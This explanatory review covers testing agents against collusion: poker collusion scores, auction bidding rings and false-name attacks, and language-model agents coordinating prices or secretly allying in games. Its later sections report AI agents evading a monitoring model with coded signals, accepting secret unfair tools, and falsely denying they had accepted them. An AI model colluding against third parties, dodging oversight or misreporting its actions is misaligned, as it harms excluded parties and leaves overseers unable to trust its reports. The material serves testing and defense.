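Mazrooei and colleagues then built 14 agents, seven strong and seven weak. The weak ones sorted their hands into only a few groups and treated all the hands in a group alike. Each set had a normal player and two colluders, who cooperated only when they were at the same table. It also had a defender, who used the defensive strategy only against a colluding pair, and a "paranoid" player, who always used it. The remaining two agents represented poor players who help others by mistake. One always played as if the player on its left were its partner, and the other did the same with the player on its right.

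Every possible trio played a million hands. The table shows average winnings in mbb/game.

| Agent | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders (average of the two) | 36.4 | −11.7 |
| Defender | 32.4 | −14.7 |
| Normal player | 32.1 | −14.8 |
| Paranoid player | 20.1 | −16.9 |
| Helps left neighbour | 3.5 | −28.7 |
| Helps right neighbour | −10.7 | −51.8 |

The colluders' lead looks small because each met its partner in only 12 of its 78 trios. According to the thesis, the strong colluders won a combined 86.4 mbb/game in those matches, compared with 38.9 for the strong defender and strong normal player in the matches they shared. The weak colluders won a combined 24.0 in their shared matches, although each lost money overall, while the weak defender and weak normal player lost a combined 14.2 in theirs.

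The defender's lead of 0.4 over the normal player is not evidence that defending works. Results vary from hand to hand by roughly 2,800 mbb, so even after 78 million hands each average has a standard error of about 0.3. The defender also changed its play in only two of its 78 trios, so any benefit would be hard to see in the average.

The result is much clearer for the paranoid player, which assumes collusion at every table. The strong version won 12 mbb/game less than the normal player, a drop of more than a third. Even if constant defence saved the whole 59 mbb/game that a colluding pair can take, it would raise average winnings only if colluders sat at more than about one table in six.

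### The collusion table

Winnings alone are a poor guide to who is colluding, since good players also win. Mazrooei and colleagues instead calculate how each player's decisions affect everyone's expected winnings. They use a value function, as AIVAT does, but keep the effects of players' moves as well as the effects of luck. If *Vⱼ* is the estimate of what player *j* will win, the effect of player *k* on player *j* is

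*C*(*j*, *k*) = Σ [ *Vⱼ*(after the move) − *Vⱼ*(before the move) ],

where the sum runs over all of *k*'s moves in the hand. If B's expected winnings rise by 2 when A raises, that adds 2 to A's effect on B.

The paper works through this example for three players:

| Effect on | A's moves | B's moves | C's moves | Chance | Result of the hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | +13 | +1 | −20 | −9 |
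| B | +8 | −6 | +2 | −25 | −21 |
| C | −5 | −7 | −3 | +45 | +30 |

(The published table has +2 for C's effect on A. This must be a misprint, because the effects in each column have to add up to zero.)

A and B both lost money in this hand, and C won 30, but the cards alone were worth 45 to C. A and B helped each other with their moves and cost C 12, which the final result doesn't show.

Mazrooei and colleagues compute two scores for each pair from the table. The total impact score adds up the effects of both players' moves on the pair. For A and B, it is −3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = 12. In a three-player zero-sum game, this score always equals the harm that the pair's moves do to the third player, here 5 + 7.

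The marginal impact score measures how much better each player treats its partner than it treats the others. A's moves were worth 8 to B and −5 to C, a difference of 13. B's moves were worth 13 to A and −7 to C, a difference of 20. The pair's score is therefore 33. The other pairs score far lower:

| Pair | Total impact | Marginal impact |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 12 | 33 |
| A and C | −10 | −14 |
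| B and C | −14 | −19 |

One hand proves nothing, so the method averages the scores over every hand that a pair played together.

### Where the colluders ranked among 91 pairs

The 14 agents form 91 pairs, of which only two were colluding on purpose. Mazrooei and colleagues scored every pair with two value functions. For version A, they assumed that everyone would finish the hand like the strong normal player, and for version B, like an agent of medium strength. The table gives each pair's rank, with its score in mbb/game in brackets.

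| Pair | Total impact, A | Marginal impact, A | Total impact, B | Marginal impact, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong colluders | 1 (100.6) | 2 (109.2) | 1 (89.0) | 2 (110.7) |
| Weak colluders | 2 (38.6) | 3 (45.4) | 4 (30.6) | 3 (41.7) |
| Strong and weak right-helpers | 3 (37.5) | 1 (119.6) | 3 (34.8) | 1 (123.8) |
| Strong left-helper and right-helper | 4 (34.9) | 4 (21.9) | 2 (36.6) | 4 (35.3) |
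| Highest-scoring other pair | 5 (9.2) | 5 (5.4) | 5 (13.3) | 5 (14.0) |

Both colluding pairs were in the top four every time. A ranking by money would have put the weak colluders eleventh, behind ten pairs of strong agents.

The other two pairs in the top four were false alarms. With a 95 percent interval of about ±15 on each score, the method could not reliably separate the weak colluders from accidental ones by total impact. This is not surprising, because when the right-helper sits immediately to the left of the left-helper, each plays as the other's partner, as real colluders would. Slany and Kienreich had the same problem in the prisoner's dilemma, where ordinary play triggered cooperation that looked like a secret arrangement.

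Another score in the thesis removes one of the two false alarms. It is the smaller of the two amounts that each player's moves add to the pair's joint winnings, so a pair scores high only if both members contribute. The two right-helpers fall to −13.9, while the strong colluders score 41.4 and the weak ones 4.1. The strong left-helper and right-helper still score 9.6, higher than the weak colluders.

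A score based only on how each partner's moves affect the other worked badly, ranking the strong colluders ninth and the weak ones seventeenth. The colluders apparently gained mostly by taking money from the third player, which this score doesn't measure.

The value function also has to reflect sensible play. Mazrooei tried one that assumed everyone would call every bet to the end of the hand. With that function, four of the five scores failed to pick out the colluders from just three pairs in two test matches. An investigator should also choose the value function before looking at the suspects' hands. Kim and Sandholm's experiment showed how easily a value function chosen afterwards can make a player look like a winner, and choosing one that way could also make an honest pair look guilty.

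None of the scores detected a third type of colluder, which could only distinguish good cards from bad ones. These colluders lost a combined 19 mbb/game even when they played together. The method relies on the effects of successful collusion, so it can miss partners who try to collude and fail.

### How many hands detection takes

Each pair played together in 12 trios, so the main results use 12 million hands per pair. Mazrooei and colleagues repeated the analysis of version B with a tenth of the data, or 100,000 hands per trio. The strong colluders ranked first on both scores, while the weak colluders ranked fourth on total impact and third on marginal impact.

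The scores themselves became less stable. The strong colluders' marginal impact fell from 110.7 to 73.0, and the two right-helpers' fell from 123.8 to 39.2. With a tenth of the hands, an interval of ±15 should widen to about ±47, which is more than the weak colluders' total score of 31.4. The weak colluders' high rank could therefore justify further investigation, but it isn't enough to establish that they colluded.

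At 100,000 hands per trio, each pair plays 1.2 million hands. Mazrooei and colleagues note that professional online players often play more than 400,000 hands a year. At 400,000 a year, two partners who played all their hands together would need three years to produce as much data. Strong colluders may be detectable earlier, but a pair that changes accounts every few months might never leave a long enough record.

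### Policing real games

Mazrooei and colleagues used artificial agents in this experiment because they knew of no suitable human data with known colluders. They meant the ranking to help decide which players human experts should investigate first. In 2012, the poker site PokerStars relied on players to report suspected collusion, which could lead to a detailed expert review. According to the thesis, its software also warned security staff about specified unusual patterns. Such rules find only the kinds of collusion that someone has already described.

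The same shortage of examples affects other games. *Collusion Detection in Team-Based Multiplayer Games* (2022) argues that models trained on known colluders miss new methods, and that the necessary data often do not exist. It instead uses unsupervised learning to look for players who behave differently from the rest, without labelled examples.

Yan proposes a more direct check for suspected card sharing, which is to list the moves that would make sense given only the player's own cards, then the moves that would make sense given the partner's cards as well. A move is suspicious if it appears only on the second list. In one real online bridge game, a player with five good diamonds and three spades had to name a suit. Diamonds was the natural choice, but the player bid spades, and the partner turned out to hold six of them. A lucky guess or a misclick could explain one such bid, so Yan would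 look for a pattern over many games and allow for the player's skill. A poker site could make the same comparison because it deals the cards.

A profitable program can play for real money for weeks. Paterson and Sanders ran theirs, called Patrick, in January and February 2023. It played 64,267 hands against 7,159 different players, at tables with a big blind of two cents. It failed five times during the trial, four times from outside causes such as power cuts and once because the poker site had changed its appearance. Patrick played alone, so the trial did not test how a group would have fared.

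Patrick's accounts show how much the house fee matters to colluders. Patrick won 138 mbb per hand before the fee and paid 108 of that to the site. The pair trained by Mazrooei and colleagues gained about 29 mbb per hand each, in a different form of poker with no fee. At Patrick's tables, a gain of that size would have covered little more than a quarter of the fee, so partners would also have needed to play well enough to beat the other players without colluding.

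## Testing auctions and bidding agents against rings

A bidding ring is a group of bidders who collude in an auction. The ring takes money mainly from the seller, whereas colluding poker players take it from another player, so the agent under test may be the program that runs the sale. Rings are common among human bidders. In *Collusion through Communication in Auctions*, Agranov and Yariv (2017) counted 438 bid-rigging cases among 1,423 US antitrust cases.

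### Who loses to a ring

In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three bidders value an item at 10, 8 and 3. If each bids its value, the first wins, pays 8 and gains 2. No bidder can do better alone. The winner's own bid doesn't affect the price. The bidder that values the item at 8 could win only by bidding above 10, and would then pay 10.

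If the top two bidders form a ring and the one with value 8 stays out, the price falls from 8 to 3, which shifts 5 from the seller to the ring. No other pair can gain, because the price stays at 8 if the bidder with value 3 colludes with either of the others. Graham and Marshall (1987), in *Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions*, state the general rule that a ring gains only if it contains the bidders with the two highest values. A tester should therefore average the seller's loss over many draws of the values.

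If all three bidders collude, the price falls to the reserve price, the lowest the seller will accept. A program that learns its reserve price from experience, for example by lowering it whenever an item goes unsold, can lose even more. A single bidder who holds out loses the item to a rival, but a ring of all the bidders can refuse to bid until the reserve has fallen and then buy cheaply. To find this attack, a tester has to let the attackers plan over a series of auctions.

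A bidding agent outside the ring is safer. If the agent values the item at 10 and its two rivals collude, the ring still bids 8, the higher of their two values, so the agent still pays 8. But rivals who can predict the agent's bid could raise theirs to 9.99 and cut its gain from 2 to 0.01. The agent still cannot lose money in this auction if it never bids above its value. Graham and Marshall report that auctioneers use a similar method against rings, inventing a higher bid when they think the leading bidder will bid more.

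### How losing bidders can win for nothing

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction extends the second-price rule to several items. Bidders state what each item or package is worth to them, and the auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total stated value. Each winner then pays the difference between the highest total stated value the others could have had without it and the total they get with it. As in the second-price auction, no bidder acting alone can gain by misstating its values.

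Suppose one bidder offers 10 for two items together and has no use for just one. Two others each want a single item and value it at 3. If everyone bids their true value, the package bidder wins, because 10 is more than 3 + 3, and it pays 6. The table shows what happens if the other two raise their bids.

| Bids for the single items | Winner | Payments | Gains of the two single-item bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
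| 3 and 3 | Package bidder | 6 | 0 and 0 |
| 10 and 3 | Single-item bidders | 7 and 0 | −4 and +3 |
| 10 and 10 | Single-item bidders | 0 and 0 | +3 and +3 |

When both single-item bidders bid 10, they win everything and pay nothing. Each pays the difference between the highest total stated value the others could have without it and the total they have with it. Both totals are 10, so the payment is zero.

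The ring gains 6, the seller loses 6, and the package bidder loses the 4 it would have gained. Together they lose 4 because the items go to bidders who value them at 6 in total, not 10.

As in the odd-one-out game, a search that changes one attacker's bid at a time would miss this attack, because the pair loses 1 in total if only one of them bids 10.

Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, describe the same attack with spectrum licences. One bidder values a pair of licences at $2 billion, and two others each value a single licence at $0.5 billion. If those two each bid $2 billion for one licence, they each win a licence and pay nothing. Ausubel and Milgrom count this among the weaknesses that help explain why sellers rarely use VCG auctions.

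Once both have agreed to bid 10, neither can gain by breaking the deal, so the deal is coalition-proof. But each has to trust the other, because a member who goes back to bidding 3 still wins its item for free and leaves its partner to pay 7.

The attack can also fail if the ring faces a bidder it did not expect. If someone else offers 4 for either item, each ring member has to pay 4 for something it values at 3.

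### One bidder under two names

The VCG auctioneer sees only names and bids, so one bidder with two accounts can do what the ring did. Suppose a bidder values each item at 3 and the pair at 6. It loses to the package bidder if it bids honestly under one name. If it enters as two bidders who each offer 10 for one item, it wins both and pays nothing. Ausubel and Milgrom describe the same trick for the spectrum licences. Because one bidder owns both accounts, it doesn't have to trust a partner.

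False names can help a bidder that would have won anyway. If it values each item at 6, its honest bid of 12 for the pair wins at a price of 10. If it splits that bid into two bids of 6 under different names, each name pays 10 − 6 = 4, for a total of 8.

*VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) points out that false identities are much easier to create online than in an auction house, and gives an example in which the attack backfires. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) studies a stronger attacker, who can withdraw some false bids after learning the allocation and payments. A tester should therefore give even a lone attacker several accounts, and let it cancel bids if the platform allows that.

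These attacks depend on the package bidder, who wants both items or neither. If that bidder instead valued each item separately at 5, every ring member who won with a bid of 10 would pay 5 for an item it values at 3. Ausubel and Milgrom show that neither a ring of losing bidders nor a bidder using false names can profit if the items are substitutes for every bidder, which roughly means that a higher price for one item never reduces demand for another. If even one bidder violates this condition, some set of values for the others makes both attacks profitable. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* proves a related result that a single bidder can check. That bidder can't profit from false names if, for all the other bidders combined, an extra item is worth less the more items they already have.

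A tester who simulates only bidders with separate values for each item will therefore find no such attack, so the test needs at least one bidder who wants a package of items.

### What holds a ring together

In the second-price auction with values 10, 8 and 3, the ring is self-enforcing. The designated winner bids 10, as it would without a ring. The partner with value 8 gains nothing by breaking the agreement, because it would have to beat that bid.

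In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so the designated winner must bid barely more than 3 to buy the item for about 3. Its partner could then bid slightly higher, win the item and gain almost 5. To prevent this, the designated winner would have to pay its partner about 5 to stay out, which is everything the ring saves, so an equal split of 2.5 each isn't enough.

Robinson (1985), in *Collusion and the Choice of Auction*, showed that rings are stable in open ascending auctions but not in sealed auctions where the winner pays its own bid. Ascending auctions resemble second-price ones because the price stops rising when the winner's last rival drops out. The designated winner can also immediately outbid a disloyal partner.

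Marshall and Marx (2006), in *Bidder collusion*, found that a ring that can only recommend bids and arrange payments can eliminate all competition among its members in a second-price auction but not in a first-price one. A ring that controls its members' bids can do so in both. An operator who runs every account in the ring has this control, so a first-price auction protects a seller only against rings of separately owned bidders.

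A ring also has to find out which member values the item most, and members may lie about this. Graham and Marshall describe a way to get honest answers for a second-price auction:

1. An organiser pays each member a fixed sum in advance.
2. Each member privately reports its value to the organiser.
3. Only the member with the highest report makes a serious bid in the main auction.
4. If it wins, it pays the seller the auction price. It also pays the organiser the amount by which the second-highest report in the ring exceeds that price.

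In the example, the winner pays 3 to the seller and 5 to the organiser, for a total of 8, the same as in an honest auction. The winner's own report doesn't affect this total, so members have no reason to lie. The organiser sets the fixed sums so that it breaks even on average. Each member's expected gain rises with the size of the ring, which gives members a reason to let others in.

Rings whose members cannot pay one another do worse. McAfee and McMillan (1992), in *Bidding rings*, show that such a ring does best when its members submit identical bids, which leaves the choice of winner to chance. A ring that can make payments and exclude newcomers in effect holds a second auction among its members.

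*A Study of Collusion in First-Price Auctions* (Pesendorfer, 2000) examines two cartels, one in Florida and one in Texas, whose members were convicted of rigging first-price auctions for school milk contracts. One cartel divided the market among its members, and the other also paid members not to bid. Both arrangements were nearly optimal for the firms when there were enough contracts to share.

### How rings of people behave in experiments

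Agranov and Yariv ran laboratory auctions with pairs of bidders whose values ranged from 0 to 100. Letting the bidders chat before bidding lowered prices only slightly. When they could also send each other money afterwards, the price was close to zero in more than 70 percent of auctions, and the seller earned less than a fifth of what it earned without communication. Results were similar in the two auction formats tested.

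When the price was close to zero, winners sent their partners 44 percent of their gain on average, and most often half, although nothing forced them to pay and a purely selfish winner would have kept the money. In a first-price auction, many partners trusted the winner and gave up a chance to outbid it.

Hinloopen, Onderstal and Treuren (2019) tested a simpler setting in *Cartel stability in experimental first-price sealed-bid and English auctions*. They told groups of three bidders each other's values and about a non-binding agreement that only the bidder with the highest value would enter. The groups kept this agreement more often in ascending auctions than in first-price ones, as Robinson's theory predicts.

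The bidders in this second experiment could not chat or pay each other, which may explain why the format mattered more. The attackers in a test need to be able to transfer money if real attackers could, because an auction that looks safe without transfers may fail once attackers can share their gains.

### Low bids without any agreement

Programs can also learn to bid low without forming a ring. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two Q-learning programs bid repeatedly for items worth 1 to each program. The researchers ran 1,000 experiments of a million auctions each. The programs learned to bid close to 1 in second-price auctions, but their average bid in first-price auctions was 0.24.

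This reverses the usual advice that first-price auctions are safer. Banchio and Skrzypacz trace the difference to how the winner adjusts after one program outbids the other. In a first-price auction, the winner learns to lower its bid until it wins by the smallest possible margin, which leads both programs back towards low bids. In a second-price auction, a lower bid doesn't reduce the winner's price, so the winner has no incentive to lower its bid.

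Competition returned when the programs were told the lowest bid that would have won. Each program could then calculate what its other possible bids would have earned, and it stopped overestimating the payoff from low bids that would have lost.

A ring can plan its response to an intruder, but these programs had no such plan. If two programs both bid 0.25 in a first-price auction for an item worth 1 to each bidder, each wins half the time and gains 0.375 on average. A newcomer who bids 0.30 against them wins every item and gains 0.70 each time, at least until they adapt. A tester can use such a newcomer to find out whether the bidders punish it, simply adapt, or keep bidding low.

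*Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) emphasises that the low revenue in first-price auctions came from specific Q-learning programs. Rawat (2023), in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, tested this more widely, with up to 100,000 simulated auctions per trial. The better format for the seller depended on the bidding software:

| Bidding software | Format with higher revenue |
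|---|---|
| Q-learning, constant values | About equal |
| Contextual bandits, which learn which bids pay in which circumstances | Second-price |
| Budget pacing, which spreads a fixed budget over many auctions | First-price |

When bidding programs had no budget, the number of bidders affected revenue more than the auction format or the details of the learning method did. Its effect was about 11 percent of average revenue in the simplest Q-learning experiment and 29 percent in one with contextual bandits. When programs had budgets, the tightness of the budget had the largest effect.

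Rawat warns that budget pacing can look like collusion in the data even though it calls for the opposite remedy. An operator who sees low bids may suspect learned collusion and switch to a second-price auction. If the bidders are only managing their budgets, the switch would lower revenue further.

Language models can also bid low without an agreement. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 bid against each other in 300 first-price auctions per run, with no way to communicate. Some prompts included a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments, and others included a reminder that higher bids win more often. Each bidder's average profit was 11.5 percent of the item's value with the first reminder and 0.6 percent with the second, which implies that the seller received about 77 percent and 99 percent of the value,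 respectively.

In all these auctions, the models learned the lowest bid that would have won. This information made the Q-learning programs competitive but did not stop GPT-4 from bidding low under the first prompt. A remedy that works for one kind of bidder therefore needs testing again with another.

*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) describes simulated power companies whose learning programs kept prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude, particularly when the limits of the power network restricted who could supply whom. The results met several separate criteria for tacit collusion, meaning coordination without an explicit agreement, but the paper presents them as a warning and not as conclusive.

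A tester can tell a ring from low bids of this kind by cutting the suspected members' communication and payments, or by replacing one member with an independent bidder. If bids stay low, the cause is probably something other than an agreement, such as the software or the prompt. Banning accounts helps only against a ring, though the seller loses the same amount either way.

### Language-model traders in a double auction

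*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested language models that could talk to each other. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both post prices, and a trade takes place when a buyer offers at least what a seller asks. Five sellers, each with a cost of $80 per lot of metal, faced five buyers who valued a lot at $100. Each agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. Agrawal and colleagues took $90 as the competitive price.

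They varied four things:

- **Communication:** Sellers could either send all the other sellers a message each round or not communicate at all.
- **Model:** The sellers were all GPT-4.1, all Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or three of the former and two of the latter.
- **Pressure:** In some sessions, a message from the chief executive threatened to decommission sellers that failed to maintain healthy profit margins.
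- **Oversight:** In some sessions, another model read the sellers' messages. If it found strong evidence of collusion, it limited all further messages to five characters.

The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 sellers in the communication, pressure and oversight experiments. The number of lots is a rough estimate from the sellers' total profit and average margin, and the buyers' profit is derived from that estimate.

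| Condition | Average price | Sellers' profit | Lots traded (estimate) | Buyers' profit (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 | $980 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 | $410 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 | 58 | $800 |
| Messages and pressure | $96.26 | $378 | 23 | $90 |
| Messages, pressure and oversight | $96.16 | $450 | 28 | $110 |

If every agent had traded one lot at $90 in every round, they would have traded 150 lots, and each side would have earned $1,500. The sellers earned far less in every condition because they missed so many trades. When they could send messages, they coordinated more, and their asking prices rose above $90 and moved closer together. But the buyers often refused these prices, so the sellers' profit seems to have fallen too. The buyers probably lost more, mainly from missed trades and partly from higher prices.

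The effect of messages on prices and profits is uncertain. Agrawal and colleagues ran only ten sessions with messages and ten without, and the 95 percent intervals overlap for both measures. The sellers' average profit without messages could plausibly be anywhere from $385 to $919.

The effect of pressure on prices is much clearer, but it isn't necessarily due to collusion. As Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge, a seller threatened with decommissioning for low margins has a reason to hold out for a high price whatever the others do. All the sellers under pressure could also exchange messages. Sessions with pressure but no messages would show how much of the price rise depended on coordination.

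Oversight lowered prices when there was no pressure but made almost no difference under pressure. Some sellers kept trying to coordinate after the overseer restricted their messages, for instance by sending a downward arrow to suggest lower prices.

Prices and profits also varied with the sellers' model. GPT-4.1 sellers traded at an average of $91.44 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers at $88.63, while the mixed group traded at $89.37 and made the highest average profit, $638. The all-GPT-4.1 group earned $603 here but $451 in the communication experiment, possibly because the buyers here were a mixture of both models. A tester should therefore vary the victims' model as well as the attackers'. Both models are now well behind the best available, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current agents.

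Each seller was trying to maximise its own company's profit, so the experiment did not test a coalition's best attack. Sellers with a shared reward and time to practise might have learned to ask for less and trade more often. The low profits are therefore not evidence that the buyers could resist a well-trained ring.

### Auction rules that resist groups, and their cost

A seller can limit its loss to a ring by raising the reserve price. Graham and Marshall show that the best reserve price rises with the size of the ring. Suppose five bidders have independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the item is worth nothing to the seller. Without a ring, the best reserve price is 0.5. A ring of all five acts like one bidder with the highest of the five values, so a reserve price of *r* earns the seller *r*(1 − *r*⁵) on average, which is highest when *r* is about 0.70. The table gives the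 seller's average revenue.

| Reserve price | No ring | Ring of all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.672 | 0.484 |
| 0.70 | 0.639 | 0.582 |

The higher reserve recovers about half of what the seller loses to the ring, but it costs the seller 0.033 per auction when the bidders are honest. The seller therefore gains overall only if such rings appear in more than about a quarter of auctions. The higher reserve also leaves the item unsold 17 percent of the time instead of 3 percent, even though at least one bidder always values the item more than the seller does.

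Switching to sealed first-price bids is another option. In the experiment by Hinloopen and colleagues, this format earned the seller more than the ascending auction, but the item went less reliably to the bidder who valued it most. Bidders also can no longer simply bid their value, because the best bid in a first-price auction depends on what others will bid.

Klemperer (2002) considers a compromise, the Anglo-Dutch auction, which is an ascending auction that ends with a round of sealed bids. Bidders can still learn from each other's bids in the early rounds. In the sealed round, a ring's designated winner cannot respond to a partner who breaks the agreement, so breaking it becomes more attractive.

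In auctions of several items, a seller can block the VCG attack by selling the items only as a bundle. In a second-price auction for the bundle, the two single-item bidders would have to pay 10 for items worth a total of 6 to them, so the package bidder would win. But the package bidder would pay only 3, compared with 6 in an honest VCG auction. And if the other two valued their items at 8 each, the package bidder would still win the bundle, which it values at 10, although the best allocation would be worth 16. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* likewise gives low total value as the main disadvantage of false-name-proof auctions.

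Rules about disclosing bids and identities can reduce one threat and worsen another. Telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won made Q-learning programs bid more competitively. But Graham and Marshall note that announcing every bidder's identity and bid would help a ring reward loyal members and punish cheaters. A seller can avoid part of this conflict by telling each bidder the price it had to beat without naming anyone.

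Strict identity checks stop bidders from using false names, but in a first-price auction they can also help a ring. Marshall and Marx show that collusion in these auctions is less profitable when ring members can secretly bid through someone else, because they can then cheat on the ring. In a VCG auction, false names are the greater danger, so the checks are more likely to be worthwhile.

### Screening bids for signs of a ring

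Economists look for rings by searching for bids that independent bidders would be unlikely to make. Identical bids are one sign, because a ring without side payments may have no better strategy. Another is several ring members submitting bids that are close together, which Marshall and Marx predict when a ring in a first-price auction cannot control its members. In the example with values 10, 8 and 3, the designated winner has to bid about 8 to keep its partner from outbidding it. The winner would prefer to bid much less, so the ring needs another bid just below 8 to keep it from doing so.

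In some Japanese procurement auctions, where the lowest bid wins, the suspicious pattern was the opposite, with very few losing bids just above the winning one. A winner in that position could usually have asked for a little more without losing the contract, as an independent firm would be expected to do. To detect both this pattern and the ring that Marshall and Marx describe, a screen has to look for gaps as well as close bids.

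A ring can also imitate competition. Graham and Marshall report that members bid against each other early in an ascending auction to hide their collusion, then stop before they affect the price. Counting active bidders is therefore a poor way to detect a ring.

Honest bidders may trigger a screen too. Two companies with the same bidding software and similar valuations may submit nearly identical bids without contact, and programs that pace their budgets may lower their bids at the same time. The poker scores had a similar weakness, since they ranked some accidental partners as high as real colluders.

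A tester can measure both missed rings and false alarms in simulation, where the bidders' values and the ring's members are known. Hinloopen and colleagues used the same set of values in every treatment, which made differences between auction formats easier to see. A tester can similarly run each set of values once with a ring and once with independent bidders. The price difference between the two runs is the seller's loss. The ring runs show how many rings the screen misses, and the independent runs show how many honest groups it flags. The independent runs should include learning programs and bidders that pace their budgets, as well as bidders that follow the textbook strategy, or the false-alarm rate will look too low.

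## Testing language-model agents against coalitions of other agents

Language-model agents now divide up work, check each other's results and choose products for their users. Other agents can collude against them in these jobs, as in auctions and poker. A tester needs to know how much more a third party loses when the other agents coordinate than when the same agents act separately. Few of the experiments published in 2026 measured this. Most measured whether models agree to collude, or how they communicate when they can do so in private.

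### Why exact methods do not carry over

To compute a coalition's best attack exactly, a program needs a list of possible moves, the probability of each of the agent's replies, and a payoff for every outcome. All three are a problem when the agent is a language model. A limit hold'em player who faces a bet has at most three options, but an agent sending one message of 200 letters and spaces has 27²⁰⁰ possible messages, a number with 287 digits.

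The agent may also reply differently to two messages that have the same content but different wording, so a tester can only sample its strategy. Payoffs are often implicit. A user who asks for "a good supplier" hasn't said how much a late delivery matters, so the tester has to choose a measure, such as the price paid, before calculating any loss.

Opponents can harm a language-model agent by persuading it as well as by outplaying it. In principle, the agent can avoid any extra loss from persuasion. Attackers' messages cannot lower the safe value of a game, because the agent can always ignore them. But honest agents send messages too, and an agent that ignores all messages loses the information in theirs.

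### What excluded players lost

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* comes closest to a direct test. Four models played together, and two of them could share a tool that the others didn't know about. The tool was either a private message channel or a source of strategic hints for the pair, such as not to challenge each other.

The models played two games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and claim the cards match a target card, and the loser of a challenge risks elimination. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if the river gets too dirty, and can freeze a neighbour for five turns. The pair received the tool partway through a series of games, while a control group of the same models continued without it.

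The table gives average scores per game before and after that point. The last column subtracts the control group's change from the change with the tool.

| Game and tool | Players | With the tool | Control group | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bar, channel | Colluders | 10.3 → 31.8 | 8.4 → 8.7 | +21.2 |
| Liar's Bar, channel | Excluded | 3.0 → 3.1 | 3.9 → 3.9 | +0.1 |
| Liar's Bar, hints | Colluders | 11.9 → 21.9 | 8.4 → 8.7 | +9.7 |
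| Liar's Bar, hints | Excluded | 2.4 → 3.1 | 3.9 → 3.9 | +0.7 |
| Cleanup, channel | Colluders | 6.8 → 5.9 | 6.3 → 6.0 | −0.6 |
| Cleanup, channel | Excluded | 5.5 → 0.3 | 5.3 → 5.8 | −5.7 |
| Cleanup, hints | Colluders | 6.4 → 6.6 | 5.8 → 5.6 | +0.5 |
| Cleanup, hints | Excluded | 6.2 → 0.1 | 5.8 → 6.3 | −6.7 |

In Cleanup, the excluded players lost almost everything, even though the colluders gained little or nothing. In Liar's Bar, the colluders tripled their score with the channel, with no measurable loss to the excluded players. A tester who looked only at the colluders' gains would have judged Liar's Bar dangerous and Cleanup safe.

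After the channel opened, the colluders in Cleanup still used the freezing move in about 65 percent of their actions, but they probably stopped aiming it at each other. The excluded players had spent 31 percent of their actions cleaning and 26 percent freezing others before the channel opened. Afterward, they almost stopped doing either.

In Liar's Bar, the excluded players averaged 0.9 less than the control group before the channel opened and 0.8 less afterward (3.1 compared with 3.9), so opening the channel does not seem to have hurt them. The study's index of equality fell in both games, but in Liar's Bar it fell only because the colluders gained. A drop in equality is therefore not evidence that anyone was exploited.

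The Cleanup result shows exploitation, though by weak players. All four models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters and were far behind current ones. Each condition had only three series of games. Nobody trained the pairs to attack, so a better pair might do more damage in Liar's Bar. The study also didn't calculate what score an excluded player could have guaranteed itself, so it is unclear how much of the loss was avoidable. A control pair that accepted the channel but never got to use it would show how much of the harm came from the offer itself, which can make a model more hostile without any coordination.

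### Agreeing to collude

The larger models in the study didn't play the games. They only decided whether to accept a tool, so their results are about willingness.

Ten of twelve models accepted both the channel and the hints at least 98 percent of the time, although the offer described these tools as secret and unfair. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. When a neutral description left out the unfairness, Qwen accepted the channel 58 percent of the time and the hints 90 percent of the time, while Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49 percent of the time.

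Four newer models also responded to the wording. The table gives the percentage of 50 offers that each accepted.

| Model | Channel, "unfair" | Channel, neutral | Hints, "unfair" | Hints, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 100 | 68 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 100 | 28 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The neutral columns are the better guide to the risk because a real attacker has no reason to call its offer unfair. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted harmless tools with similar neutral descriptions at most 37 percent of the time, so the results in those columns don't just reflect a habit of accepting anything described neutrally.

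Removing GPT-4.1's instruction to maximise survival and points also lowered its acceptance of the hints from 100 to 14 percent, but its acceptance of the channel stayed at 100 percent.

Willingness to collude doesn't guarantee a coalition either. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints under the original instructions, but it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97 percent of the time. Claude refused every invitation, so only 3 percent of GPT-4.1's offers led to an alliance. GPT-4.1 could have formed an alliance every time if it had been playing with other models.

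Testers should use system logs rather than the agents' own reports to establish whether an alliance formed. In the study's follow-ups with the four newer models after they had accepted a secret tool, the models denied accepting it in 72 of 456 reports.

### When a subgroup works against the common goal

In many deployments, all the agents are supposed to be on the same side. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies teams that divide software tickets, schedule hospital patients or arrange meetings. Each task has an explicit score for the whole team, which removes the problem of implicit payoffs, and this score splits into a share for each agent.

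They describe an agent with divided loyalties as maximising

(1 − λ) × the team's goal + λ × the coalition's goal.

At λ = 0 the agent works only for the team, and at λ = 1 only for the coalition. The models don't calculate λ, so the researchers raise or lower it with instructions and infer the result from what the agents do.

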